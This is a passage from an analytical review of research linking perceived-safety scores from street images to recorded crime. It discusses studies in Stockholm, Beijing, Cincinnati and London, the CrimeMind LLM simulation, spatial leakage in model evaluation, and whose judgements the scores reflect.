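Raters may also have reacted to the reputation of the north's high-rise estates, many of them from a large public housing programme called Miljonprogrammet. The regression gives this idea little support, because large-scale estates scored almost the same as comparable areas elsewhere after the researchers allowed for income, crime and the other factors (coefficient −0.021, p = 0.84). But many of these estates are in low-income areas, so adjusting for income may have hidden the effect. Recognising an estate could also make it seem safer to residents who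 feel they belong there.

### Single streets in Beijing

A base area contains many streets, so the Stockholm results can't show whether the streets that look unsafe are the ones with crime. Gu and colleagues tested this in Chaoyang, a Beijing district of about 3.5 million people. They divided its road network into 9,654 street segments and scored 160,000 images from 2018 and 2019 with a perception model trained on Chinese data. They matched the scores with police records for 2019, which contained 13,930 thefts and 1,959 robberies and assaults.

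The researchers counted a street as looking safe if its score was above the district average, and as actually safe if the police had recorded no crime there that year. This gives two kinds of match and two kinds of mismatch. The percentages are shares of all streets, with theft and violent crime treated separately.

| Looks | Recorded crime | Type | Theft | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | Match | 34.7% | 43.3% |
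| Unsafe | At least one | Match | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Unsafe | None | Mismatch | 40.5% | 47.6% |
| Safe | At least one | Mismatch | 13.2% | 5.0% |

For theft, 53.8% of streets were mismatches, slightly worse than the roughly 51% expected by chance if scores and theft were unrelated. The figure is high partly because the cut-off is the average score, so about half of all streets count as looking unsafe, while only a quarter had a recorded theft. Even if every street with a theft had looked unsafe, 27% of streets would still have been mismatches.

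In Chaoyang, streets that looked safe were somewhat more likely to have recorded crime than streets that looked unsafe. At least one theft was recorded on 28% of the safe-looking streets and 22% of the unsafe-looking ones. For violent crime, the figures were 10% and 8%. Both crime and high perceived-safety scores were more common in the west of the district, where the streets are denser and the economy is more developed.

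The method is crude in other ways. It counts a street with one theft in 2019 the same as the street with 186. A long street also has more places where a crime could happen than a short one. Gu and colleagues found that streets that looked safe but had crime tended to be longer, with more people and more places that attract crowds.

The evidence on what those streets look like is less consistent. In the paper's results, safe-looking streets with theft had fewer walls, and those with violent crime had more greenery. But the paper concludes that no streetscape feature was significantly associated with a street looking safe but having crime.

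An experiment on street images from 18 large American cities suggests how a single feature could make safety scores diverge from recorded crime. Zhuo (2024) describes the work, done with Keith Chen and Emily Owens, in *Essays in the Economics of Crime and Policing*. They trained some models to predict safety ratings and others to predict recorded crime nearby, weighting each crime by its estimated cost. They then used generative AI to add trash or graffiti to street images while keeping the rest of the scene the same.

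Adding trash to street images raised the predicted cost of crime within 100 metres by 12%. Adding graffiti raised predicted crime by less, but it may also have raised the predicted safety score. Zhuo suggests that this is because graffiti often appears in lively areas. The experiment shows how the models respond to edited images, not what effect graffiti would have on a real street. But a model that has learned to associate graffiti with lively streets could give a higher safety score to a street with more crime.

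### Why small and large areas can give opposite answers

Chaoyang and Stockholm are very different places, so area size is only one possible reason for their different results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of area size within one city, Cincinnati, in *A Multiscale Assessment of the Impact of Perceived Safety* (2024). They compared perceived safety with street theft and street robbery at four area sizes, using negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts such as crimes.

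Safer-looking places had more theft and robbery when compared by street segment or census block, but less when compared by block group, which combines several blocks. At the level of census tracts, which are larger still, perceived safety had no significant relationship with these crimes.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by how easily people can avoid places that look unsafe. Someone walking home can often take the next street instead, which leaves fewer potential victims on the street they avoid. Avoiding a whole neighbourhood is much harder for people who live or work there.

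A reversal like this is possible even if every street's score and crime count stay the same. Suppose neighbourhood A has a back street with a score of 2 and 5 thefts, and a shopping street with a score of 6 and 15 thefts. In neighbourhood B, the back street scores 4 and has 1 theft, and the shopping street scores 8 and has 9. Within each neighbourhood, the safer-looking street has more theft. But B looks safer than A on average, with a score of 6 compared with 4, and has fewer thefts per street, with 5 compared with 10.

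Averages over large areas also hide most of the differences that people see. In Cincinnati, scores varied more within block groups and tracts than between them, while the opposite was true for street segments and blocks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that tracts are too large for this kind of analysis.

The other cities roughly fit this pattern.

| Place | Unit | Crime measure | Recorded crime in safer-looking places |
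|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang | Street segments | Any theft; any violent crime | Slightly more |
| Cincinnati | Street segments and blocks | Street theft and robbery | More |
| Inner London | Output Areas | Theft per resident | Slightly more |
| Cincinnati | Block groups | Street theft and robbery | Less |
| Stockholm | Base areas | Outdoor crime, mostly per resident | Less |
| Cincinnati | Census tracts | Street theft and robbery | No clear difference |
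| New York | Zip codes | Homicides | Fewer across broad parts of the city, no clear local difference |

Only the Cincinnati study changed the size of the areas while keeping the city and the crimes the same. The other studies also differ in what they control for, and the Inner London and Chaoyang comparisons control for nothing. So the table is consistent with an effect of area size but can't establish one.

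### Which crimes, and per how many people?

There is little reason to expect a perceived-safety score to relate to pickpocketing and vandalism in the same way, since a pickpocket needs a crowd and a vandal may prefer to have nobody around. Gu and colleagues found more theft in safer-looking places, but they cite research in which such places had less drug-related activity. Crime type does not always matter this much. In Chaoyang, the differences for theft and violent crime were in the same direction and of similar relative size, and in Stockholm all four crime measures had negative coefficients.

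Studies of similar crimes can also find conflicting links between how places look and crime. A conference abstract, *Micro-built environment and crime*, reports more street crime in places that looked safer, as was found in Inner London. But it reports less street crime in places that looked wealthy, while in Inner London such places had more theft.

Crime patterns also vary by time of day. Abraham and colleagues cite earlier research on Stockholm that found property crime concentrated on the outskirts in the afternoon, while violent crime was likely to happen in the centre at night. Comparing daytime images with crimes from all 24 hours therefore mixes daytime and night-time conditions. They suggest using only crimes committed in daylight, although Stockholm's daylight hours vary so much over the year that day and night are hard to define consistently.

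The choice of denominator can matter just as much. For example, a business district with 500 residents, 20,000 people present during the day and 100 thefts a year would have 200 thefts per 1,000 residents but only 5 per 1,000 people present. A suburb with 5,000 residents, 2,000 people present during the day and 20 thefts a year would have 4 per 1,000 residents and 10 per 1,000 people present. The business district's rate is 50 times the suburb's by the first measure and half the suburb's by the second. If the district also looks safer, the safer-looking place has more thefts per resident but fewer per person present.

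Inner London's theft rates are per resident, which exaggerates the risk to individuals in places such as the City of London, where far more people work than live. Some of the 0.18 correlation may come from this exaggeration. Someone deciding where to walk would want to know the risk per person present, while a police force deciding where to send officers may care more about total crimes.

Abraham and colleagues used the resident population for most of Stockholm but the daytime population for seven central areas, where few people live but there is too much crime to leave out. It is unclear whether the regression includes these seven areas. The paper starts with 419 base areas and excludes 25, which should leave 394, but it reports 387, seven fewer. Including them matters because the centre looks safe but has high crime, so the average relationship doesn't hold there.

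### What the average says about one street

A statistically significant relationship can still be weak, because significance means only that a relationship as strong as the one observed would be unlikely if the true relationship were zero. In Stockholm, a p-value of 0.016 with 387 areas corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.12 between total crime and the score, after allowing for the other factors.

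Of two Stockholm areas that are alike in everything else the researchers measured, the one that looks less safe would have more recorded crime about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate is based on a correlation of −0.12 and assumes that scores and crime rates roughly follow bell curves. By the same reasoning, the safer-looking of two Output Areas in Inner London would have the higher theft rate about 56% of the time.

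The Stockholm result supports the claim that, across the city, areas with more recorded crime tend to look somewhat less safe than similar areas with less. It could help the city choose areas to investigate, such as those in the north where the score and the police records disagree. But the result is based on averages over whole areas, and in Cincinnati the relationship reversed when researchers analysed streets instead of block groups. So we can't infer from the Stockholm result whether an unsafe-looking street has more crime than the next street.

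In Chaoyang, which has figures for individual streets, streets that looked unsafe were less likely to have a recorded theft than streets that looked safe. The police recorded no theft in 2019 on 78% of them, compared with 72% of the streets that looked safe.

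## How do the scores enter a crime forecast, and what do they add?

Researchers use street images in crime models in three ways. Some add the perceived-safety score to a statistical model as one input among many. Others train a model to link images directly to recorded crime, without using the score. Others give the score to simulated offenders, who treat a low score as a sign that nobody is watching. Where researchers have measured the benefit, it is mostly modest. The two main studies that use the score itself leave out past crime, so they can't show whether the score would improve the forecasts police can already make.

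### What counts as added value

A score's added value is how much a forecast improves when the score is added to the inputs already available. A score can predict crime fairly well on its own and still add almost nothing, because it may repeat information in the other inputs.

For example, suppose that last year's crime in each area has a correlation of 0.9 with this year's. A danger score, which is just the safety score reversed, has a correlation of 0.3 with this year's crime and also 0.3 with last year's. On its own, last year's crime explains 0.9² = 81% of the variation in this year's crime, and the score explains 0.3² = 9%. Together they explain

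*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of the two inputs with this year's crime, and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The result is 81.1%, so the score adds only 0.1 percentage points. If its correlation with last year's crime were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the two inputs would explain 85.5%, and the score would add 4.5 points. The score is therefore most useful where it differs from the map of past crime and is right, perhaps in a newly built district with no crime history.

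Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, suggests that an image adds most when what is being predicted is visible and existing data predict it poorly. Tan tested this on seven city features, none of them crime. For building type, which usually shows in the façade, three vision-language models were right 72 to 77% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common type. For population, the models' average errors were 2.03 to 2.65 points on a scale from 0 to 9.9, while taking the median of the five nearest areas gave a lower error of 1.78.

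For prediction, crime seems more like population than building type, because a photograph rarely shows a crime and a city with good police data already has figures for every area. Tan also found that images were more useful where existing data were sparse. In predicting the number of floors in a building, images beat nearby map data by about 5 percentage points when the nearest labelled building was within 100 metres, and by more than 30 points when it was over 400 metres away.

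How much a safety score adds to a crime forecast depends heavily on the baseline. A score might improve a forecast based on census data without improving one that also uses past crime. Similarly, adding a photograph to a street corner's location helped one of Tan's models detect kerb ramps, but no model did better from the photograph than the city's own register of ramps.

### The score as one input among many

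*Analyzing Urban Crime Through Street View Imagery* (2024) adds perception scores to a model of outdoor crime in Toronto. The researchers collected images of 20,040 intersections. The police had recorded outdoor crime at 2,854 of them in 2018, and the researchers randomly chose the same number with none recorded. For each intersection in both groups, they had census data, the share of the image taken up by each of 19 kinds of object, and scores for safety, beauty, wealth, liveliness, boredom and depression. A model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 produced the scores.

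Adding the safety score to the census data improved the model's fit, and intersections with recorded crime looked less safe on average. The beauty score improved the fit more than the safety score did, and the 19 object shares improved it more than any perception score.

The object shares may have done better because the perception model used only those shares, such as the proportions of road, vegetation and buildings, to predict how people would vote. The safety score therefore summarized information the researchers already had, although a good summary can still help a simple regression. They trained the safety model only on images with scores more than 1.8 standard deviations from the average, which would be about 7% of images if the scores followed a bell curve. The model classified about 79% correctly. The score is probably less reliable for a street of average appearance.

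In the study's main result, a model combining all the inputs could tell intersections with crime from those without it 86% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much the safety score added, because the model also used the census data and object shares. It also comes from a sample in which half the intersections had crime, compared with only 14% of intersections citywide.

If the model were right 86% of the time both for intersections with crime and for those without, then across the whole city it would flag about 2,450 correctly and about 2,410 wrongly, so only about half of its warnings would be correct. The crimes and the intersections' labels also come from the same year, so the study tests whether images can help identify where crime was recorded, not whether they can forecast where it will occur the next year.

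People's ratings of street images can sometimes capture information that object counts miss. In *“Eyes” on the Street*, a study in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, 4,800 people rated 8,249 images of Chicago on how appealing, complex, memorable, open to view and enclosed the scenes were, but not on how safe they looked. Models trained on these ratings then scored 187,048 images. Objects in the images best predicted violent crime, while the modelled ratings best predicted non-violent crime. A safety score may therefore be worth testing separately for each type of crime.

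### Predicting crime straight from images

A model can also learn from police data which streets tend to have crime, without anyone rating how safe they look. This avoids relying on people's sense of danger, which may be wrong. But the model still has to find a reliable link between how a street looks and the crime that happens there, and the results so far are often weak.

In *CityLens*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 17 vision-language models score street images on 13 features, such as greenery, façades and sidewalks, taken from *Urban Visual Intelligence* (Fan, Zhang, Loo and Ratti, 2023). They averaged each feature's scores over ten images per census tract and used a regression to predict the number of violent crimes. The features explained between 0.7% and 11% of the variation, depending on the vision-language model. UrbanVLP, an image model designed for cities, explained 15%. By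 comparison, features from the best vision-language model explained 59% of the variation in building height.

When the data covers few areas, a model can also mistake coincidences for patterns. *Eyes on the Streets* (Qi, Luo and Chi, 2024), a student project at Cornell Tech, counted objects in 13,636 images of New York and used the counts to try to predict arrest rates in 71 districts. A simple linear regression explained 2.6% of the variation. A decision tree explained 12%, but its two most important predictors were aeroplanes and cats. The paper suggests that the aeroplanes may indicate airports, where there is more security, but doesn't explain the cats. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worse than predicting the average rate for every district.

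Guo, Harris and Zhu (2025) provide a more useful comparison in *How well do street view images predict crime rates in London?*, because they tested image features alongside other information about each area. They trained their models on 1,000 small census areas in London and predicted crime rates in another 500. They chose the areas at random within groups of similar deprivation, so that both rich and poor places were represented.

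The share of rented homes, the number of points of interest (such as shops and restaurants) and access to transport were generally the most important predictors. Image features improved accuracy for some crimes, such as criminal damage and arson. For criminal damage, the images may simply show the results of earlier offences, such as graffiti, and a map of past crime would often include those offences too.

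Guo and colleagues used image features rather than a perceived-safety score, so their results don't directly measure what the score would add. But the results do show that data on renting, shops and transport, which a city can get without analysing photographs, are a strong alternative.

Another approach is to ask a general model which places look dangerous and use the answer as the forecast. Bieri, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCity3D*, did this for part of Buenos Aires, using views from a three-dimensional model of the city built from aerial images. For each view, they measured its similarity to the phrases "dangerous neighborhood" and "safe neighborhood". If these similarities are *d* and *s*, the danger score is

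*e*^*d* / (*e*^*d* + *e*^*s*)

For example, similarities of 0.12 and 0.10 give a score of 0.505. Such scores can be useful even when they are close together, because the test compared only their order with the order of the crime figures.

The danger scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the density of recorded crimes involving a weapon. The model gave high danger scores to the port and a large park, although most of the armed crime was elsewhere. Adding phrases based on knowledge of the area raised the correlation to 0.42, but Bieri and colleagues acknowledge that adding them is hard to justify, since large parks don't have less crime everywhere. Ratings from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54.

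The best result, 0.67, came from a model trained on crime data from some of the neighbourhoods and tested on the others. So local crime data helped more than better questions about what looked dangerous. But the training and test neighbourhoods came from the same part of one city, which can make a model look better than it is.

### Leakage between neighbouring areas

Spatial leakage happens when a model's training data includes areas close enough to the test areas to reveal information about them. Neighbouring streets tend to have similar buildings, residents and crime rates. If researchers choose test streets at random, the training data often includes the street next door, so the test is easier than forecasting crime in a district outside the training data.

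Suppose a city has ten districts, each with its own style of building. Differences between the districts account for 60% of the variation in crime, and how a street looks is unrelated to crime within any district. If researchers split the data at random into training and test sets, the model can identify each district from its buildings, predict that district's average crime rate and explain 60% of the variation. If they hold back a whole district for testing instead, the model has not been trained on that district's building style, so the photographs don't help it predict crime there.

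This can inflate the images' added value as well as the model's accuracy. If census data alone explained 40% of the variation in crime in that city, adding images could raise the figure to 60%, but adding a list of district names would raise it just as much. If the model already included past crime in nearby streets, the images might add nothing.

A master's thesis on London shows how leakage can also come from the crime data. In *Crime Rate Prediction from Street View Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kadiyam (2021) trained a neural network to predict crime rates from four street images and the local population density. The network explained 51% of the variation in burglary, 44% in robbery, 50% in other thefts and 49% in vehicle crime. Leaving out population density made little difference.

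These figures are much higher than those in *CityLens*, but Kadiyam predicted a smoothed map of crime. Smoothing spreads each crime over the surrounding area, so one burglary can raise the values of several neighbouring grid cells. If one of these cells is in the training data and another is in the test data, the same burglary counts in both. Kadiyam spaced out the image locations in different cells, which reduces overlap between the photographs but not between the crime values. It is unclear how much of the 44 to 51% comes from the overlap in crime values.

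House prices in *CityLens* are a similar case. The dataset gives each census tract the average price for its ZIP code, so several tracts can have the same value. Tan found that 68% of the sampled tracts shared their value with at least one of their five nearest neighbours in the dataset. A model can then get the right answer by copying a neighbour, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether it could detect price differences within a ZIP code.

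The usual remedy is to split the city into blocks and test the model on blocks it hasn't seen. Researchers can also hold back whole cities. *UrbanFusion* (Mühlematter, Che and colleagues, 2026) built a general model of urban places from images and maps, and kept six of the 56 Place Pulse cities out of its training for this reason. Such tests are not yet routine. Tan reviewed 33 studies that predicted features of buildings from street images and found that only four tested their models on separate areas. None of the 33 compared its image-based predictions with predictions based only on location or neighbouring buildings.

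The London comparison may also have some leakage. London has nearly 5,000 census areas of the size Guo and colleagues used, so about one in five was in the training sample. If a typical area has six neighbours, about three-quarters of the test areas would border at least one training area. This could make every type of input, not just the images, look more accurate than it is.

Splitting a city into blocks sometimes makes images look more useful. When Tan did this for building heights, the advantage of images over neighbouring buildings rose from about 12 to 21 percentage points, because the test buildings had fewer labelled neighbours to predict from. So the right split depends on the intended use. A police force with past crime data for every street should test whether images improve next year's forecast for those streets. A city that wants to use a model from elsewhere should test it on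 a city that wasn't in the model's training data.

### The score as a cue for simulated offenders

CrimeMind, the simulation described earlier, gives the score to the language model that plays the offenders, rather than learning the relationship between scores and crime from police data. Zeng and colleagues tested the simulation in Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles and New York.

The scores come from Google Street View images of each census block group, taken around 2019. A vision-language model, prompted to act as a Chicago resident trained in public safety, rates nine features from 1 to 5, including the condition of buildings, graffiti, lighting, foot traffic and signs of police patrols. It then gives an overall safety score. Anything not visible in the images counts as absent, so a street photographed early in the morning could get a low rating for foot traffic even if it is busy for the rest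 of the day.

The researchers average the scores for each block group. A second language model also combines the image descriptions into a short summary, with phrases such as "well-maintained" or "visible neglect".

The simulation then moves 1,000 offenders, 4,000 residents and 500 police officers around the city for 50 steps. When an offender reaches a block group, the language model receives the offender's profile, including gender, race and criminal record, and a list of possible targets. It also receives the number of police nearby, the area's income and poverty rate, the summary of the area's images, and its safety score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The prompt defines 0 as unsafe, lacking guardianship and suitable for crime. The model then outputs whether the offender commits a crime, with stated reasons.

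To bring the safety scores closer to people's judgements, Zeng and colleagues asked ten people to rate 100 street images. They used 70 images to improve the prompt and 30 to evaluate it. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the prompt based on example scores and how well they matched the human ratings. The correlation between the scores and the ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

This is a big improvement, but 30 images is a small sample. If the 0.79 comes from those images, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.90. The 0.79 would be too high if the researchers used the same images to decide when to stop rewriting the prompt.

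The raters also agreed with one another far more than those in Huddersfield did. Their reported consistency, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.993, implies an average correlation of about 0.93 between any two raters. The CrimeMind images may have been easier to tell apart, or ranking them in threes may have increased agreement. Either way, the 0.79 may not hold for streets that people disagree about.

The main test is the hotspot hit rate, the share of real hotspots that the simulation finds:

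*HR@K* = (real hotspots among the areas selected) / (all real hotspots)

The simulation selects the areas with the most simulated crime. It selects as many areas as there are real hotspots when *K* = 1, and twice as many when *K* = 2. In a city with 1,000 areas and 200 hotspots, it would select 200 areas when *K* = 1. If 104 of them were real hotspots, the hit rate would be 0.52. Selecting areas at random would give a hit rate of about 0.20 for *K* = 1 and 0.40 for *K* = 2.

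Zeng and colleagues removed one part of CrimeMind at a time and reran the Chicago simulation to see what each part contributes. They also measured divergence, which is zero when the simulated and real crime maps have the same distribution and rises as the distributions differ more. The error column shows the typical error in an area's share of crime, in ten-thousandths.

| Version of CrimeMind | Hit rate, *K* = 1 | Hit rate, *K* = 2 | Divergence | Error |
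|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.522 | 0.716 | 0.084 | 1.62 |
| Without the safety score | 0.465 | 0.696 | 0.160 | 3.41 |
| Without image descriptions | 0.482 | 0.708 | 0.129 | 2.93 |
| Without census and similar data | 0.498 | 0.710 | 0.095 | 2.56 |
| Without any of these three | 0.393 | 0.650 | 0.130 | 2.13 |
| Without routine activity theory | 0.364 | 0.622 | 0.075 | 4.26 |

Without the safety score, the hit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points at the strictest cut-off and by 2 points at the loosest. In a city with 200 hotspots, this would mean finding 93 instead of 104, or 139 instead of 143. Divergence nearly doubled. Removing the score also hurt the forecasts more than removing the census data, which is surprising because social and economic features mattered so much in London. But in CrimeMind, the weight of each input depends on the language model and isn't learned from crime data.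 The model's prompt also states that a low score may encourage crime.

Some of the results are hard to explain if the score simply adds useful information. Removing only the score led to higher divergence (0.160) than removing the score, image descriptions and census data together (0.130), and to higher error. The remaining inputs may mislead the language model when the score is missing, or the results may vary a lot from one run to the next. We can't tell, because the published table gives no margins of error.

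The choice of language model also affects the results. With the score and everything else included, the hit rate for *K* = 1 ranged from 0.459 with GPT-4.1 Nano to 0.561 with LLaMA3-70B. This gap of about 10 points is larger than the 5.7-point change from removing the score. But removing the score affected divergence much more than changing the language model did. The score may therefore matter more for the overall distribution of simulated crime than for finding the areas with the most crime.

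Removing a score also removes a cue that the prompt tells the language model to use, so the simulation may change for reasons other than the loss of accurate information. A better test would keep the prompt the same but randomly swap the scores between block groups. If CrimeMind did equally well with the shuffled scores, the scores would not be providing useful information about where crime happens. Tan did a similar test by replacing images with ones from other places. Accuracy on building type fell by 59 to 67 percentage points, which shows that the models were using the images.

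### What CrimeMind was compared with

In Zeng and colleagues' results, CrimeMind had the best hit rates in all four cities. However, a simpler simulation of hotspot policing had lower divergence in Chicago and Los Angeles, and lower error in Dallas and Los Angeles. In New York, a method based on *Urban Visual Intelligence*, which predicts crime from the objects in street images, had the lowest error. These results don't support Zeng and colleagues' claim that CrimeMind outperforms all the other methods on every measure.

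The image-based method's performance varied between cities. In Chicago, its hit rate for *K* = 1 was 0.306, barely above the 0.285 of a simulation in which offenders made random decisions. In Dallas and Los Angeles, it had the best hit rates of any method except CrimeMind. This again suggests that a link between images and crime in one city may not hold in another.

The most important missing comparison is with a map of past crime. Zeng and colleagues could have ranked Chicago's block groups by recorded crime in 2018 and checked how many of the top 20% were still hotspots in 2019. This forecast could be hard to beat, and it would take seconds to run, whereas CrimeMind takes about three hours. Without the comparison, the 5.7 points show how much the score improves this simulation, but not whether it would improve the best forecast a city could make with its existing data.

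Unlike models trained on crime data, CrimeMind doesn't learn from local police records, so it can't copy a neighbouring area's crime rate. In principle, this could make it useful in a city with poor records. But its language models' training data may include information about crime in Chicago, and the prompt names the city. Tan found that two of three models predicted population about as well from images of the wrong city as from images of the right one, as long as the prompt still named the right city. CrimeMind would need a test in places that its language models' training data barely covers.

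The simulation also has a link between perceived safety and crime written into its prompt, which states that a "low environmental safety score may encourage crime motivation". Simulated offenders therefore tend to choose places that look unsafe. Real offenders may instead go where there are crowds and money, as the thefts in Inner London and Chaoyang suggest. Zeng and colleagues propose using CrimeMind to test policies, including changes to a street's appearance. But a simulated clean-up could reduce crime simply because of that line in the prompt.

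## Whose sense of safety does the score record?

A model trained on Place Pulse predicts the average first impression of online volunteers, most of whom have probably never seen the street in person. In Place Pulse 1.0, about three-quarters of the volunteers were men. Researchers have found few clear differences between the votes of different groups, although their tests were weak. They have found a much larger gap between how safe an area looks in pictures and how safe its residents say they feel. When a vision-language model produces the score, nobody knows whose judgements it learned from.

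### Who voted in Place Pulse

The 7,872 people who voted in Place Pulse 1.0 came from 91 countries. Salesses and colleagues asked for their age and gender after five votes. Of all participants, 76.0% said they were male and 21.1% female. The median age was 28.

We know much less about the volunteers for Place Pulse 2.0, whose votes trained many later models. Dubey and colleagues attracted them through media coverage and through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in online games, architecture, cities, sociology or urban planning. The volunteers came from 162 countries, with 31.4% in the United States, 22.4% in India, 5.8% in the United Kingdom, 4.6% in Brazil and 3.6% in Canada. The researchers recruited them in the same way as for the first version, so they may again have been mostly young men, but no one can check because the researchers did not ask for age or gender.

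Some volunteers also had far more influence than others. While 6,118 people cast a single vote, 30 cast more than 1,000 each, and one of them cast 7,168. Those 30, who were 0.04% of the volunteers, cast at least 3% of the votes.

Dubey and colleagues left out the demographic questions because Salesses and colleagues had found no sign of demographic bias. The earlier team had calculated separate scores from the votes of men and women, of people above and below the median age, and of people inside and outside the United States. Scores from the two groups in each pair correlated about as well as scores from two random groups of the same size.

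This test could easily have missed a moderate difference between men and women. If women voted as often as men, they cast fewer than ten safety votes per image, well short of the 22 to 32 needed for a stable score. Both the women's scores and the random group's scores would then have been noisy.

Pairwise voting also hides differences in how afraid people are overall. Suppose women find every street more frightening than men do but rank the streets in the same order. Both groups will give the same answer when asked which of two streets looks safer, even if the women would rather not walk down either.

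### A survey designed to compare groups

Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, collected the information that Place Pulse 2.0 lacks. They recruited 200 people in each of five countries: Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States. Half were women, and about two-fifths were over 50. The participants reported their income, education, race and ethnicity, and answered a short personality questionnaire. For each of ten questions, each participant compared five pairs of images drawn from a set of 400. The images showed the centres of Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco, and the survey did not name the cities.

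Among the ten questions, "safe" produced the most differences between groups within a country, all of them in the American sample, which came from San Francisco and Santa Clara. Safety scores there differed between people with low incomes and those with middle and high incomes, and between people with bachelor's degrees and those with postgraduate degrees. Men and women differed on safety only when the researchers pooled all five countries. Age groups did not differ significantly on safety anywhere, and the Chilean and Singaporean samples showed no demographic differences on any question.

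This survey's results are weaker than its title suggests, though later papers cite it as evidence that groups see streets differently. It compared men and women on ten questions, in each of five countries and in the pooled sample, for a total of 60 tests. Three were significant at the survey's cut-off of 0.05, which is about as many as would be expected by chance. The group scores could also rest on as few as four comparisons per image.

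The tests compare each group's average score, but these averages are hard to interpret when the scores come from pairwise votes. Every vote for one image is a vote against another, so a group's average is almost fixed in advance. The averages can still differ if one group more often answers that both images are the same, or if different images have enough votes to be included for each group. So we can't tell from a significant difference in averages which group feels less safe.

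American participants rated their own country's city, San Francisco, 0.31 standard deviations safer than the other four cities, and Nigerians rated Abuja about 0.2 safer. For participants from the other three countries, the difference was 0.05 or less in either direction. These figures mix familiarity with real differences between the cities. But participants from all five countries together gave Amsterdam the highest median safety score, while the Dutch rated it slightly less safe than the other four cities. Quintana and colleagues suggest that people judge a street against what they are used to at home.

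They also scored the images with a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0. Its median safety score was 15% higher than the participants' median, which they describe as overestimation. Some of the difference may arise because the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, although both run from 0 to 10. The model's score is its estimated probability that an image belongs with the safest-looking images, multiplied by ten, while the participants' scores are Q-scores calculated from their own votes.

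### People who see the picture and people who live there

Local raters do not solve the problem, because people from the same city may still not know the street. *Assessing differences in safety perceptions using GeoAI and survey across neighbourhoods* (Kang, Abraham and colleagues, 2023) compared the Stockholm image scores described earlier with the city's 2020 safety survey. Stockholm residents provided the judgements for both, but they answered very different questions.

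The image scores came from residents choosing between two streets picked at random from anywhere in the city, while the survey asked 20,781 residents aged over 14 about their own lives and neighbourhoods. Kang and colleagues used three of the survey questions: whether people had worried about becoming a victim of crime in the past year, whether they felt safe going out alone late at night, and how safe they felt in their neighbourhood.

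The researchers averaged both measures over 419 base areas and found a correlation of 0.286. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, then in about 59% of pairs of areas the better-looking one would also be the one where residents feel safer, compared with 50% by chance. The survey had only about 50 respondents per area, so sampling error probably lowers the correlation somewhat.

To find out where the measures diverge, the researchers standardised both and subtracted the survey result from the image score. They call the difference "perception bias", although neither measure records actual danger. A positive value means that an area looks safer than its residents feel. The researchers then ran regressions that controlled for income, land use, distance from the centre and the values in neighbouring areas.

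Economically lively areas tended to look safer than their residents felt. For every extra 10 percentage points of commercial land, the image score was about 0.08 higher and the survey measure about 0.05 lower, excluding any effect from neighbouring areas. Areas with more bars also had higher image scores, but the number of bars was not clearly related to how safe residents felt. Kang and colleagues think that busy shopping streets remind raters of the prosperous inner city, while residents know about the crime and disturbance that crowds can bring. Time of day could also explain some of the gap, since the images show streets in daylight and the survey question was about going out late at night.

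The gap was also wider where more residents were over 65, by about 0.21 for every ten percentage points. Kang and colleagues attribute this to older people overestimating their risk of becoming victims. Earlier research supports that idea, but the Stockholm comparison doesn't test it. It uses averages for whole areas, so it can't show that the older residents were the ones who felt unsafe. Older people may also be more afraid because a robbery would injure them more seriously, even if they judge its likelihood correctly.

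The researchers also checked whether the image scores depended on who voted. They calculated separate scores from the votes of men, women, people under 50, and people over 50. Each group's scores had a correlation of between 0.79 and 0.86 with the scores from all voters, and the average scores did not differ significantly. They concluded that the make-up of the raters had minimal effect.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak because each group's scores are compared with an overall score that includes the group's own votes. Women cast 60% of the votes. If men's and women's scores were unrelated but equally spread, and the overall score were their weighted average, women's scores would still correlate with it at 0.83. The actual correlation was 0.86. Men's scores correlated at 0.79, well above the 0.55 expected in the same hypothetical case, so men and women do seem to agree somewhat, but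 the published figures don't show how much. The comparison of averages adds little, for the reason given above.

A local model reproduced the residents' votes better than a global one trained on Place Pulse, with a typical error of 0.9 points on the nine-point scale compared with about 1.4. The local model had an advantage because it learned from votes on images in the same sample. Quintana and colleagues recommend adjusting models with local votes. In Stockholm, though, scores from a model trained on local votes correlated at only 0.286 with how safe residents felt.

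### When a vision-language model is the rater

A vision-language model can rate streets without recruited voters, but its standard of safety still has a source. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) examine this in most detail in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*. In the August 2026 version, they asked four models to classify street images from 56 cities as safe or unsafe and to justify each answer with three keywords.

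The researchers used the 1,530 images in Place Pulse 2.0 that had at least 22 safety votes. They labelled an image safe if its score from those votes was at or above the median and unsafe otherwise. This rule labelled 51.0% of images unsafe, averaged over the cities. The table shows the models' answers to a neutral prompt, which does not describe an observer.

| Model | Images called unsafe | Correlation with votes across cities | Slope |
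|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The models' F1 scores for identifying safe images were between 65.4% and 69.4%, but a model that called every image safe would have scored up to about 66%. The correlations are better evidence that the models respond to the images. Cities with more unsafe-looking images according to the votes also tended to have more according to the models.

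The slope shows how much the share of images a model calls unsafe rises when the share according to the votes rises by one percentage point. Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of images in three cities are unsafe according to the votes, and 8%, 23% and 38% according to a model. The correlation is 1, because the points lie on a line. But the slope is 0.5, so the gap between the safest-looking and least safe-looking cities is 30 percentage points according to the model and 60 according to the votes. A planner could use the model's answers to rank the three cities but not to judge how far apart they are.

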